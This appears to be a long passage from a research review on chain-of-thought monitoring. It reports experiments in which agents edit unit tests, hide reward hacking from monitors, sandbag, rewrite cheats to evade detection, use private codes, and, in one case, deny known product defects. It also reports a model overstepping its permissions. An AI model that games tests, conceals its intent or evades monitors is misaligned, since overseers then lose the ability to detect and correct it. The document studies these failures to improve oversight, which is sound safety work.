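- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
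- *Process* tests use problems with only a few valid routes to the solution, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests use something measurable in the output, such as whether the code games its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. But models were very hard to monitor in a test of whether they were telling users what the users wanted to hear.

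Models were easier to monitor when OpenAI had them reason for longer on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues found that texts omitting the hint were longer, but they compared texts that a model had written for different questions. Difficulty may explain their result, because hard questions probably produce long texts, and they found fewer mentions of the hint on harder questions.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. This takes more computing time and slightly reduces capability, which the researchers call a *monitorability tax*. Asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, also made monitoring easier. The useful information was mostly in the reasoning the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, rather than in the reply.

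The most relevant baseline result comes from two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. There were good reasons to expect it to fall, since length limits push models to write less, and Anwar and colleagues note that compressing the reasoning is one way training can weaken its connection to behaviour. Two runs are not many, and OpenAI warned that the result might not hold at larger scales. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues now expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor as they scale (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reports similar concerns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing out their reasoning.

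One apparent fall in monitorability during training was a measurement error. The test was for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers sampled each problem 30 times with a planted reason to sandbag and 30 times without, then kept the problems where the reason seemed to make the target behaviour more common. If the reason has no real effect, roughly half of the problems will still pass this filter by chance.

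Late in training, the planted reason to sandbag had largely stopped working. Many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor found no intention to sandbag in them. This change in the model's behaviour had looked like a change in its reasoning text. The researchers fixed this by using some samples to choose the problems and the others to calculate the score, but too few valid problems then remained in the later stages for them to report a result.

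### What incomplete reasoning can reveal

Guan and colleagues give an example of useful but incomplete reasoning. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the rest. Under a strict definition, the text is unfaithful because it omits the step.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a harder case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, and others took several steps to work out.

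For each clue, the researchers measured whether the model could work it out without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 attempts where it couldn't, they found only three where the model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it. The models were much less reliable about saying that they had a clue. In an invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". The model falsely claims that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23, but its text still shows the whole calculation.

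METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often didn't mention it. Reasoning that fails to solve a problem and then arrives at the right answer is suspicious even if it doesn't explain where the answer came from.

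METR's results call for caution for three reasons. The unusual prompt it used to make the models follow the clues reliably may also have made them more open. The attempts with clues all involved problems the model couldn't normally solve, while those without clues involved problems it sometimes could, so the judge may have partly been detecting that difference. False alarms would also matter more in practice, where misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 attempts used a clue, a judge this accurate would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 that didn't, so only about a fifth of the flagged attempts would have used a clue.

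Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is often incomplete without being false. They sampled many chains of thought per question from three small models. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference, so they accept that those omissions appear to be unfaithful.

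The 90% figure could arise even if most attempts omitted the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A monitor usually sees only the text that led to the action, and that text would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Even when the text didn't mention the hint, some of the effect passed through it, so the text is part of how the model reaches its answer. The reasoning might, for example, dwell on facts that favour the professor's answer. A reader could see that the argument was slanted but not where the slant came from. This resembles the loan summaries in *MONA*, whose tone conveyed the applicant's nationality.

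### Why the baseline isn't a comparison

These tests examine existing models without matching training runs that required readable reasoning, so they can't show what the requirement would have changed. Comparing different models can't show this either. If Claude's reasoning is clearer than QwQ's, the cause could be the training data, the model size, or any other difference between them.

The usual measure can also stay the same when a model changes its strategy. Suppose a model follows a planted hint on 400 of 1,000 questions and mentions it in 100 of those cases, a rate of 25%. If, under a legibility requirement, it followed the hint only 80 times and mentioned it 20 times, the rate would still be 25%, even though the model had stopped using the hint on 320 questions. If it still followed the hint 400 times but mentioned it 360 times, the rate would rise to 90% without any change in how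 the model chose its answers.

The reward-hacking experiment by Chen and colleagues measured how often a model learned to take a shortcut, and how rarely it mentioned doing so, when the reward depended only on the answer. A proper comparison would also need a matching run with a penalty or bonus for what the model writes.

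## Penalising reasoning that mentions cheating

The 2025 OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, compares two coding agents trained on the same tasks. One lost its reward whenever its chain of thought showed an intent to cheat. There was reason to think this penalty might also stop the cheating itself. A model chooses its next step partly based on what it has just written, so an agent that writes about skipping the tests becomes more likely to skip them.

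### Monitoring without a penalty

The idea came from an earlier training run in which a monitor had worked very well. The model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, had to add features to software until a set of unit tests passed. It found two shortcuts that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Training reinforced both until the researchers fixed the flaws that allowed them.

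The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple prompt to look for this sort of cheating. One version saw everything the agent wrote and did, while another saw only its actions and final output. Both shortcuts leave recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could count the actual cases of cheating with a text search and compare the monitor's results against that count.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Share of flags that matched the text search |
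|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates both monitors' precision because they flagged any kind of cheating, while the text search recognised only these two kinds. The monitor that read the reasoning also found cheats that worked on only a few problems, such as copying a reference solution from files that someone had forgotten to delete.

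The researchers rarely came across cheats that this monitor had missed, but they hadn't searched for them systematically. The 95% figure also comes from two very common shortcuts, used by an agent that had never been penalised for what it wrote.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced agent and set up tasks that made cheating easy to measure. The agent received a small codebase in which some tests failed, and it earned a reward if it made them all pass. The researchers told it in the prompt not to change the tests, but it was able to. Afterwards, they undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. They counted a solution as cheating if it had passed the edited tests but failed any of the originals.

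The baseline agent's reward depended only on the tests. It soon learned that editing them was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated steadily more often. It wrote openly about this in its chain of thought, and halfway through training GPT-4o could catch almost every case from that text alone.

The second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor, which read only the chain of thought, flagged no cheating. Throughout training, this penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and it learned to conceal this reward hacking, so the monitor's *recall*, the share of real cases it catches, fell to nearly zero.

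The penalty therefore changed the agent's strategy on some tasks and hid it on others. The difference showed only in the results of the restored tests. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen the flags disappear and concluded that the agent had almost stopped cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, emphasises that the penalty doesn't stop most misbehaviour and makes models hide their intent. That finding matters most for safety. But the penalty also made the agent do more honest work, even though it applied only to the written reasoning, and this is just as informative about what agents learn.

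The rest of the cheating became hidden because an undetected cheat earned exactly as much reward as an honest solution. As in the invented payoff example, a larger penalty would have left those two rewards equal.

It is less clear what happened inside the agent when it cheated. Baker and colleagues describe cheats that the agent did not explicitly reason about, which suggests that it could cheat without a written plan. To confirm this, someone would have to remove the written reasoning and test whether the agent still cheated.

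### Training against the monitor or filtering with it

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to filter the trained agent's attempts. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought after each attempt, and the agent starts again if the monitor flags its reasoning. Baker and colleagues simulated this for both agents at successive stages of training, with up to 32 attempts per task.

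Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the baseline agent and cheated no more often, even with the filter in place for both. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly for the penalised agent, while it stayed low for the baseline agent.

By the middle of training, the filter frequently left no solution from the baseline agent, which cheated so often and so openly that the monitor rejected all 32 attempts. The penalised agent almost always produced something that the monitor would accept, as its training had rewarded it for doing.

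An example with invented numbers shows why the two methods produce different results. Suppose 98% of an agent's attempts are open cheats, 1.8% are honest solutions and 0.2% are cheats that the monitor misses. The filter throws out the open cheats, so 90% of what it accepts is honest. Filtering is slow, though, because there is a 52% chance that all 32 attempts are open cheats (0.98³² ≈ 0.52) and the filter accepts nothing.

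Training against the monitor starts from the same mixture but can change the nine-to-one ratio. Honest solutions and missed cheats earn the same reward, so training can increase whichever is easier for the agent to learn. If editing a test is easier than fixing the code, missed cheats can grow from a tenth of the accepted solutions to most of them. The filter can't cause this shift because it never changes the agent.

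Stopping training before the concealment begins would keep the early gain, but knowing when to stop requires a reliable measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues had built tasks with such a measure. Most real tasks lack one, and the monitor can't replace it. For this reason, OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on the chain of thought and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

### How far the result extends

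The monitor with near-zero recall could read the agent's reasoning but couldn't see its actions. Baker and colleagues left the actions out on purpose, to study the reasoning by itself. A developer would normally show the monitor both, and an edited test is easy to spot in the actions. The result therefore shows what happens to the chain of thought when training penalises it for mentioning cheating, but it doesn't estimate how much cheating a complete monitoring system would miss.

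The cheats were also very simple, so the agent lost little by not writing about them. Baker and colleagues accept that a more complicated cheat may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, and later evidence supports them. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty to lessen as larger models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

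The measure of cheating is also incomplete, because it counts only solutions that depend on altered tests. An agent that wrote the expected answers directly into its code would have counted as honest. The researchers considered the measure good enough because they inspected solutions and found that editing tests was the easiest cheat to learn. But if the penalty pushed the agent towards other cheats, some of the apparent gain in honest work was cheating that the measure missed.

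This penalty is a form of process supervision. Ought, a research organisation, had described process supervision as "safety by construction", and Baker and colleagues think their result complicates that view. The penalised agent got feedback on its reasoning but still earned its reward by passing the tests, so the two signals conflicted whenever cheating was the easier way to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might supervise only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest unsupervised for monitoring.

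*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes later work that sorts rewards on reasoning by whether they align with the outcome reward, conflict with it or are unrelated to it. OpenAI's penalty conflicted with the outcome reward, while DeepSeek's reward for using a single language is closer to being unrelated.

Even a conflict doesn't always lead to concealment. The same paper cites experiments with monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, where the outcome depended on how good the detector was, how strongly training optimised against it and how far training let the model move from its starting point. Some combinations produced honest models, and others produced models that learned concealment. When models learn concealment, it can carry over to tasks outside the training, even if the training penalised only their outputs.

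### Weaker pressures

Training can put pressure on the reasoning even if developers don't deliberately include a monitor in the reward, as few would after reading these results. Baker and colleagues list several less obvious ways this can happen.

The most common indirect pressure on reasoning is probably training on outputs. Developers train models to give answers that follow usage policies and that people prefer, and the habits this teaches can spread to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a second way this training can shape reasoning. The answer follows from the reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers. When training rewards those answers, it also reinforces the reasoning that came before them.

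Companies that show a model's reasoning to users have another reason to penalise some of what it writes. If someone asks for help making a dangerous chemical, the model may write down some of the chemistry before it decides to refuse. Training the model not to write this text may also teach it to leave harmful intentions out of its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that companies might come under legal pressure to keep incriminating reasoning out of view.

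OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for users, which leaves the original reasoning alone. This works only if the summary doesn't affect training. If users see summaries when choosing between two responses, and the model is trained on their choices, a summary that affects a choice also affects which reasoning gets reinforced.

Using a monitor only to find bugs still creates slight pressure towards concealment. Suppose an agent cheats in ten environments, and its reasoning reveals the cheat in nine of them. Engineers fix the nine that the monitor flags, so the only cheat training still rewards is the one the agent doesn't mention. OpenAI used its monitor to decide which bugs to investigate in its large training runs. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that this caused concealment, and they expected the effect to be much weaker than with a direct penalty.

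Anthropic tries to limit this problem by keeping its monitors separate from training. When a monitor finds a problem, staff look for the cause and build a small separate test that reproduces it, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview. They then fix the problem with training data that comes from neither the monitor nor the test, so the monitor can still serve as an independent check.

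Anthropic followed a related rule when an early version of Mythos Preview overstepped its permissions during internal use. It added training environments that penalise this behaviour and give no reward for finishing the task. In OpenAI's experiment, a model that hid its cheating still earned the reward for passing the tests, but in these environments a model gains nothing by misbehaving more discreetly.

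Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor resists attempts to evade it. Staff took records of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one rewrite, the monitor caught fewer of them, but every cheat still triggered enough flags to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats dropped below that level.

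In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't deliberately rewrite anything and never reads the monitor's explanations. But training repeats attempts and reinforces those that score well, over far more than 50 tries. A monitor that does well against cheating that hasn't adapted to it may therefore do badly as part of the reward.

### Reasoning text that reached the reward by accident

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Anthropic didn't train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. The April report on Mythos Preview qualified this. A technical error had let reward code read the model's chains of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics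 problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

There had been earlier cases. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Training had also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

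Redwood Research argues that the large error should have been easy to catch. If 8% of episodes are affected, a person who checks 100 random examples of what the reward code receives has a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one affected example (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also proposes an automatic test of whether the reward changes when only the chain of thought is changed.

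The exposure's effect on the models is much harder to establish. Reward code with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it. In some of the affected episodes, the reward came from preference models, which score text roughly as human raters would. Anthropic accepts that these would have put some pressure on the reasoning. But they might have favoured tidy or polite reasoning without teaching the model to hide anything. OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, specifically flagged plans to cheat.

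There was also no matching model trained without the error. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

One of Anthropic's tests gives a model a secret side task and checks whether it can finish the task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier Claude models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposure may not have caused this rise, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. The error had also affected Opus 4.6, so comparing it with Mythos Preview doesn't show how an exposed model differs from an unexposed one.

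More reassuringly, Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't relying on a private code to solve them. But a paraphrase can't reveal what a model has left out, which is the concern OpenAI's experiment raises.

METR had already asked for better evidence on this point in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report on Opus 4.6. It called the evidence about the model's ability to conceal its reasoning limited, partly because Anthropic hadn't used further training to find out how well the model could do it. METR had also seen the model write reasoning that made excuses for incomplete work, which it took as a weak sign of a tendency to obscure what was happening.

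The accidents may not be the main source of pressure on Claude's reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training but mostly not because of the accidents. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so training on answers may also shape its reasoning.

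Anthropic says a model could learn from its predecessors to leave things out of its reasoning, even if it was never penalised itself. Early in training, each Claude model learns from transcripts written by previous ones, and some older models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the example data for Mythos Preview also went through filters that could read the reasoning.

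Models can also become harder to monitor without direct pressure on their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an OpenAI researcher who attributes the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to such pressure. The commentary expresses doubt that greater capability explains all of the decline.

The Claude episode is thus poor evidence about models, but it does show that a company can let reasoning affect the reward for several releases without noticing, while sincerely stating in public that it does not.

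## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In their information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to make concealed cheating less rewarding than honest work. They kept a penalty like OpenAI's and added a bonus for reasoning that makes the output predictable, so an agent earns less reward when its answer is hard to predict from its reasoning.

### How much reasoning can tell a monitor

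Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. *Y* depends only on *X* and *O*. The monitor reads *X* and *Z* and predicts *Y* without seeing *O*.

The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated. I(Y; Z | X) is therefore how much the reasoning reveals about cheating to someone who has already read the prompt. Let δ be the extra accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

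0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The formula measures information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.04 = 0.2, so a monitor that is right 70% of the time from the prompt alone can't exceed 90% by also reading the reasoning. If the reasoning carries no information about cheating, no monitor gains anything from reading it. The bound is less useful for informative reasoning, because from 0.5 nats upwards the limit on the gain is 100 percentage points or more, which rules nothing out.

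Measuring I(Y; Z | X) takes labelled examples of *Y*, and developers often don't know in advance what misconduct to look for. The information that reasoning carries about the whole output needs no labels, and it has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the monitored property and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the total is zero, both parts are zero, so reasoning must be informative about the output to help any monitor. But reasoning can be informative about the output and still not help a monitor detect the property it is looking for. Suppose a model writes a loop half the time and a recursive function half the time, and independently cheats half the time. If its reasoning mentions only the choice between loop and recursion, it carries one bit of information about the code and none about the cheating.

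### Calculating the bonus

The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the researchers compare each output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 chains of thought:

estimate = log p(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of p(output | reasoning) over the 16 chains)

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 chains. The average is (0.8 + 15 × 0.05) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.097, and the estimate is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.097) ≈ 2.1. If the program is equally probable after every chain, the estimate is 0.

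The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output, so that long outputs have no advantage, then multiply it by a constant and cap the result. In the coding experiment, the constant was 20 and the cap was 0.5. An estimate of 2.1 for a program of 100 tokens (short chunks of text) gives a bonus of 0.42. The same estimate for a program of 50 tokens would give 0.84, which the cap reduces to 0.5. The cap matters because too large a bonus can lead the model to neglect the task. With a high cap, a 3-billion-parameter model often stopped writing usable code and produced degenerate text that scored well on predictability.

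Comparing each chain with the others exposes decoy reasoning. If a model writes a proper derivation but answers −1 regardless of what it derived, all 16 chains make −1 about equally likely, so none of them gets the bonus. But reasoning that does determine the answer also gets almost no bonus when all 16 chains lead to the same correct answer.

### Three tasks that invite cheating

The researchers built a cheat into each of three tasks:

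- **Code.** The model wrote short Python programs and earned its reward on two visible tests, while a third stayed hidden.
- **Mathematics.** The grader accepted the right answer or any negative number. The problems were hard, and the prompt hinted that negative answers earned more.
- **Lean.** The model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a theorem stating that "True" is true would pass. A judge model decided separately whether each translation was faithful.

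The agents and the monitor were all 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The researchers compared four rewards. The first depended only on task performance. The second added a penalty when the monitor suspected cheating, and the third added both that penalty and the bonus for informative reasoning. The fourth kept the penalty but replaced the bonus with a reward for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict. This last reward requires labels that developers usually lack, and it shows roughly what is achievable with them.

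| Reward | Code: cheats | Code: monitor correct | Maths: cheats | Maths: monitor correct | Lean: cheats | Lean: monitor correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task and penalty | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Task, penalty and informative reasoning | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
| Task, penalty and correct verdicts | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |

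With the penalty alone, the coding model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then went back to cheating once its reasoning could get past the monitor. When the bonus was added, the model unlearned the cheating the researchers had taught it, and genuine solutions reached 71.2%, compared with 25.4% under the penalty alone. In mathematics, cheating never became established, and in Lean it fell without disappearing. The hidden test and the judge of the Lean translations don't rely on the reasoning, so these results are good evidence that the agents changed their strategy and not just their wording.

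The monitor's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the remaining cheats were visible in the reasoning, because a monitor that never flags anything is nearly always right when a model seldom cheats. With the bonus, such a monitor would have scored 88.1% in code and 98.7% in mathematics, about the same as or better than the real one. In Lean it would have scored 74.2%, compared with the real monitor's 51.2%.

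The 92.5% for the coding model trained only on the task is also less reassuring than it looks. The monitor's instructions told it to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating. It may have been flagging thin reasoning more than admissions, because a judge model gave that reasoning very low marks for coverage:

| Reward | Code: coverage | Maths: coverage | Lean: coverage |
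|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, penalty and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 out of 4 in all nine cases, so a developer who checked only whether people could read the text would have seen no difference between these models. Coverage scores can also mislead. In mathematics, the penalised model cheated on 97% of problems but still scored 3.27 for coverage, almost the same as the model that hardly cheated. The judge apparently gave high marks to full derivations that the model then ignored.

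The broad pattern held in other models. When the researchers repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, it cheated 83% of the time with the task reward, 98% with the penalty, and 18% with the bonus as well.

The penalty alone did better with a different monitor. For the mathematics task, the monitor was a Llama model with detailed instructions that described the exploit and told it not to flag honest mistakes. In two of three runs, the penalised agent rarely cheated and got about as many right answers as an agent rewarded only for being right. In the third, it learned to cheat and hide it. Adding the bonus kept cheating near zero.

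### Losing informative reasoning without a penalty

In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning stopped revealing the cheat even when the reward did not depend on the reasoning. In Lean, the monitor that Anwar and colleagues used was right 16.0% of the time, barely better than the 14.9% it would have scored by never flagging anything.

This differs from *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, where training penalised bad outputs and the effect spread to the reasoning. Here training penalised neither bad outputs nor the reasoning. Answering with a negative number or a trivial theorem takes no planning, so once the model had learned to do it, the reasoning no longer affected the reward. The model could have kept writing the kind of derivation it wrote before training while its answers changed, without learning to hide anything.

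Outcome reward doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines several model families and finds that reasoning can become easier to monitor early in such training, but that this depends heavily on the data. Diverse tasks and examples of following instructions were critical, while very hard training tasks produced almost no improvement. Anwar and colleagues used narrow tasks, chose hard problems for the mathematics task, and made cheating easy, so their setup was probably close to the worst case.

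### The payoff example with a bonus

In the invented coding example with the 0.6 penalty, a bonus of 0.5 for reasoning that predicts the code puts the genuine solution ahead of the unwritten shortcut, but a disguised plan would beat both:

| Strategy | Passing the tests | Penalty | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shortcut, planned in plain writing | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
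| Shortcut, unwritten | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Shortcut, planned in a private code | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | **1.45** |

The first three rows match the coding experiment fairly well. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 68.4% of the coding problems on the first attempt without writing any reasoning and 69.4% with it. It could therefore omit its reasoning or make it irrelevant with little loss of accuracy, and the penalty alone encouraged this. The bonus discourages it by giving uninformative reasoning a lower reward.

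The last row shows the method's weakness. The bonus uses the agent's own probabilities, so text that only the agent understands gets the full bonus. The genuine solution scores higher only if the agent can't find a private code that works.

### Can the model learn a private code?

Anwar and colleagues tested this on simple equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044. The model earned one reward for the right answer and another if the monitor, after reading the reasoning, predicted that the answer would be wrong. The ideal strategy was to solve the equation in a code that the monitor couldn't follow.

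Without the bonus, a 3-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost every time by leaving steps out of its text and doing them internally. It wasn't very good at this, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%. With the bonus, five runs ended in three ways:

- In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor, wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations.
- In three runs, it showed more of its steps but sometimes wrote mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer. The monitor didn't know to ignore them.
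- In one run, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode. This text scored highest of all for informativeness, but the model could no longer solve the equations reliably. The monitor in this run had instructions to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked.

A 7-billion-parameter model was harder to control. It could fool the monitor and still answer correctly, and with the bonus the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of the model's reasoning. The bonus almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy only after the researchers told the monitor to allow for missing steps.

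Small models are bad at using private codes, but this may not hold for larger ones. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve a model's control over its chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, calculating the bonus with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, because a code that the monitor can't read would then get no bonus.

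### Copying answers and losing accuracy

A simpler way to make an answer predictable is to write it into the reasoning. In the Lean task, 53% of chains produced after training with the bonus contained the complete final translation, compared with none from a model rewarded for faithful translations. Most of these copies seem to have been drafts, because they typically began a little over halfway through the reasoning and the model sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by no more than about 1.5 percentage points in any of the three tasks.

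The researchers also tried to provoke copying. They trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions and, in some runs, told it how the bonus worked.

| Reward | What the prompt revealed | Accuracy | Chains with two or more copies of the answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative reasoning | Nothing | 81.6% | 3.8% | 3.81 |
| Informative reasoning | Predictable answers earn more | 91.3% | 55.1% | 3.52 |
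| Informative reasoning | The formula and how to exploit it | 90.0% | 26.0% | 3.81 |
| Task | Nothing | 91.4% | 0.6% | 3.82 |
| Task | The formula and how to exploit it | 89.8% | 2.0% | 3.85 |

A judge model flagged deliberate gaming in at most about 1% of cases, but a hint made copying common. Anwar and colleagues point out that the copying barely changed the measured information, because repeating an answer in one reasoning chain adds almost nothing to the bonus if that answer is likely after every chain. They also found no sign that the model artificially varied its outputs to increase its bonus.

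With the ordinary prompt, accuracy was nearly 10 points lower when the bonus was used. This drop didn't appear when the prompt described the grader, so its cause is unclear. The bonus also didn't improve coverage, because the model's reasoning was already nearly complete under the task reward.

The small models trained with the penalty and the bonus also solved fewer problems than those rewarded only for genuine solutions: 71.2% instead of 78.3% of coding tasks, 19.0% instead of 23.6% of mathematics problems, and 23.3% instead of 34.1% of Lean tasks. Developers who can reward genuine solutions directly would do better with that approach, but most real tasks have no check for whether a solution is genuine.

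Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that, under an automatically checked outcome reward, limiting language drift also limits the expected reward. In experiments, the drift appeared on new reasoning tasks, where training couldn't simply draw the desired behaviour out of the original model. Developers most want reinforcement learning to work on such tasks. However, the theorem concerns unusual language, while the bonus rewards information, which a model could in principle express in very strange words.

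### Repairing reasoning that training has damaged

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used the bonus to repair models whose reasoning had already become less informative. They dropped the task reward and the monitor's penalty, so the model had no particular monitor to evade. In their December 2026 summary, they propose making this repair a separate stage of training.

They also concentrated the bonus on the least informative chains, so the model gains nothing from improving its most informative ones. They added a constraint that discourages the model from changing which output follows from a given chain. This also discourages a private code, which would require familiar words to start leading to different outputs.

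One of the damaged models was a Qwen coding model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor:

| Coding model | Cheats | Genuine solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Bonus without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Bonus with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

These results include the catch rate missing from the earlier experiments. With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Without it, the model cheated least, but in many cases it wrote programs that didn't work instead of cheating.

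Anwar and colleagues suspect that the model switched to honest work, instead of describing its cheats openly, because it was more likely to write correct code than to cheat when it reasoned openly. A model that had mostly cheated openly before learning to hide it might go back to cheating openly.

A second model, based on GPT-OSS-120B, answered customers' questions for an invented company. Training on synthetic documents had taught it to deny known product defects. Further documents described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the model's reasoning revealed the concealment. The model began to disguise its reasoning, even though none of these documents contained an example of doing so. When asked about a confirmed privacy leak, it reasoned that no public advisory existed and answered "no".

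After repair, it denied 24.5% of the defects it knew about, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. But results varied widely between runs, and the average denial rate had been lower, at 14.1%, 200 steps before training ended, so more of this training doesn't reliably increase honesty.

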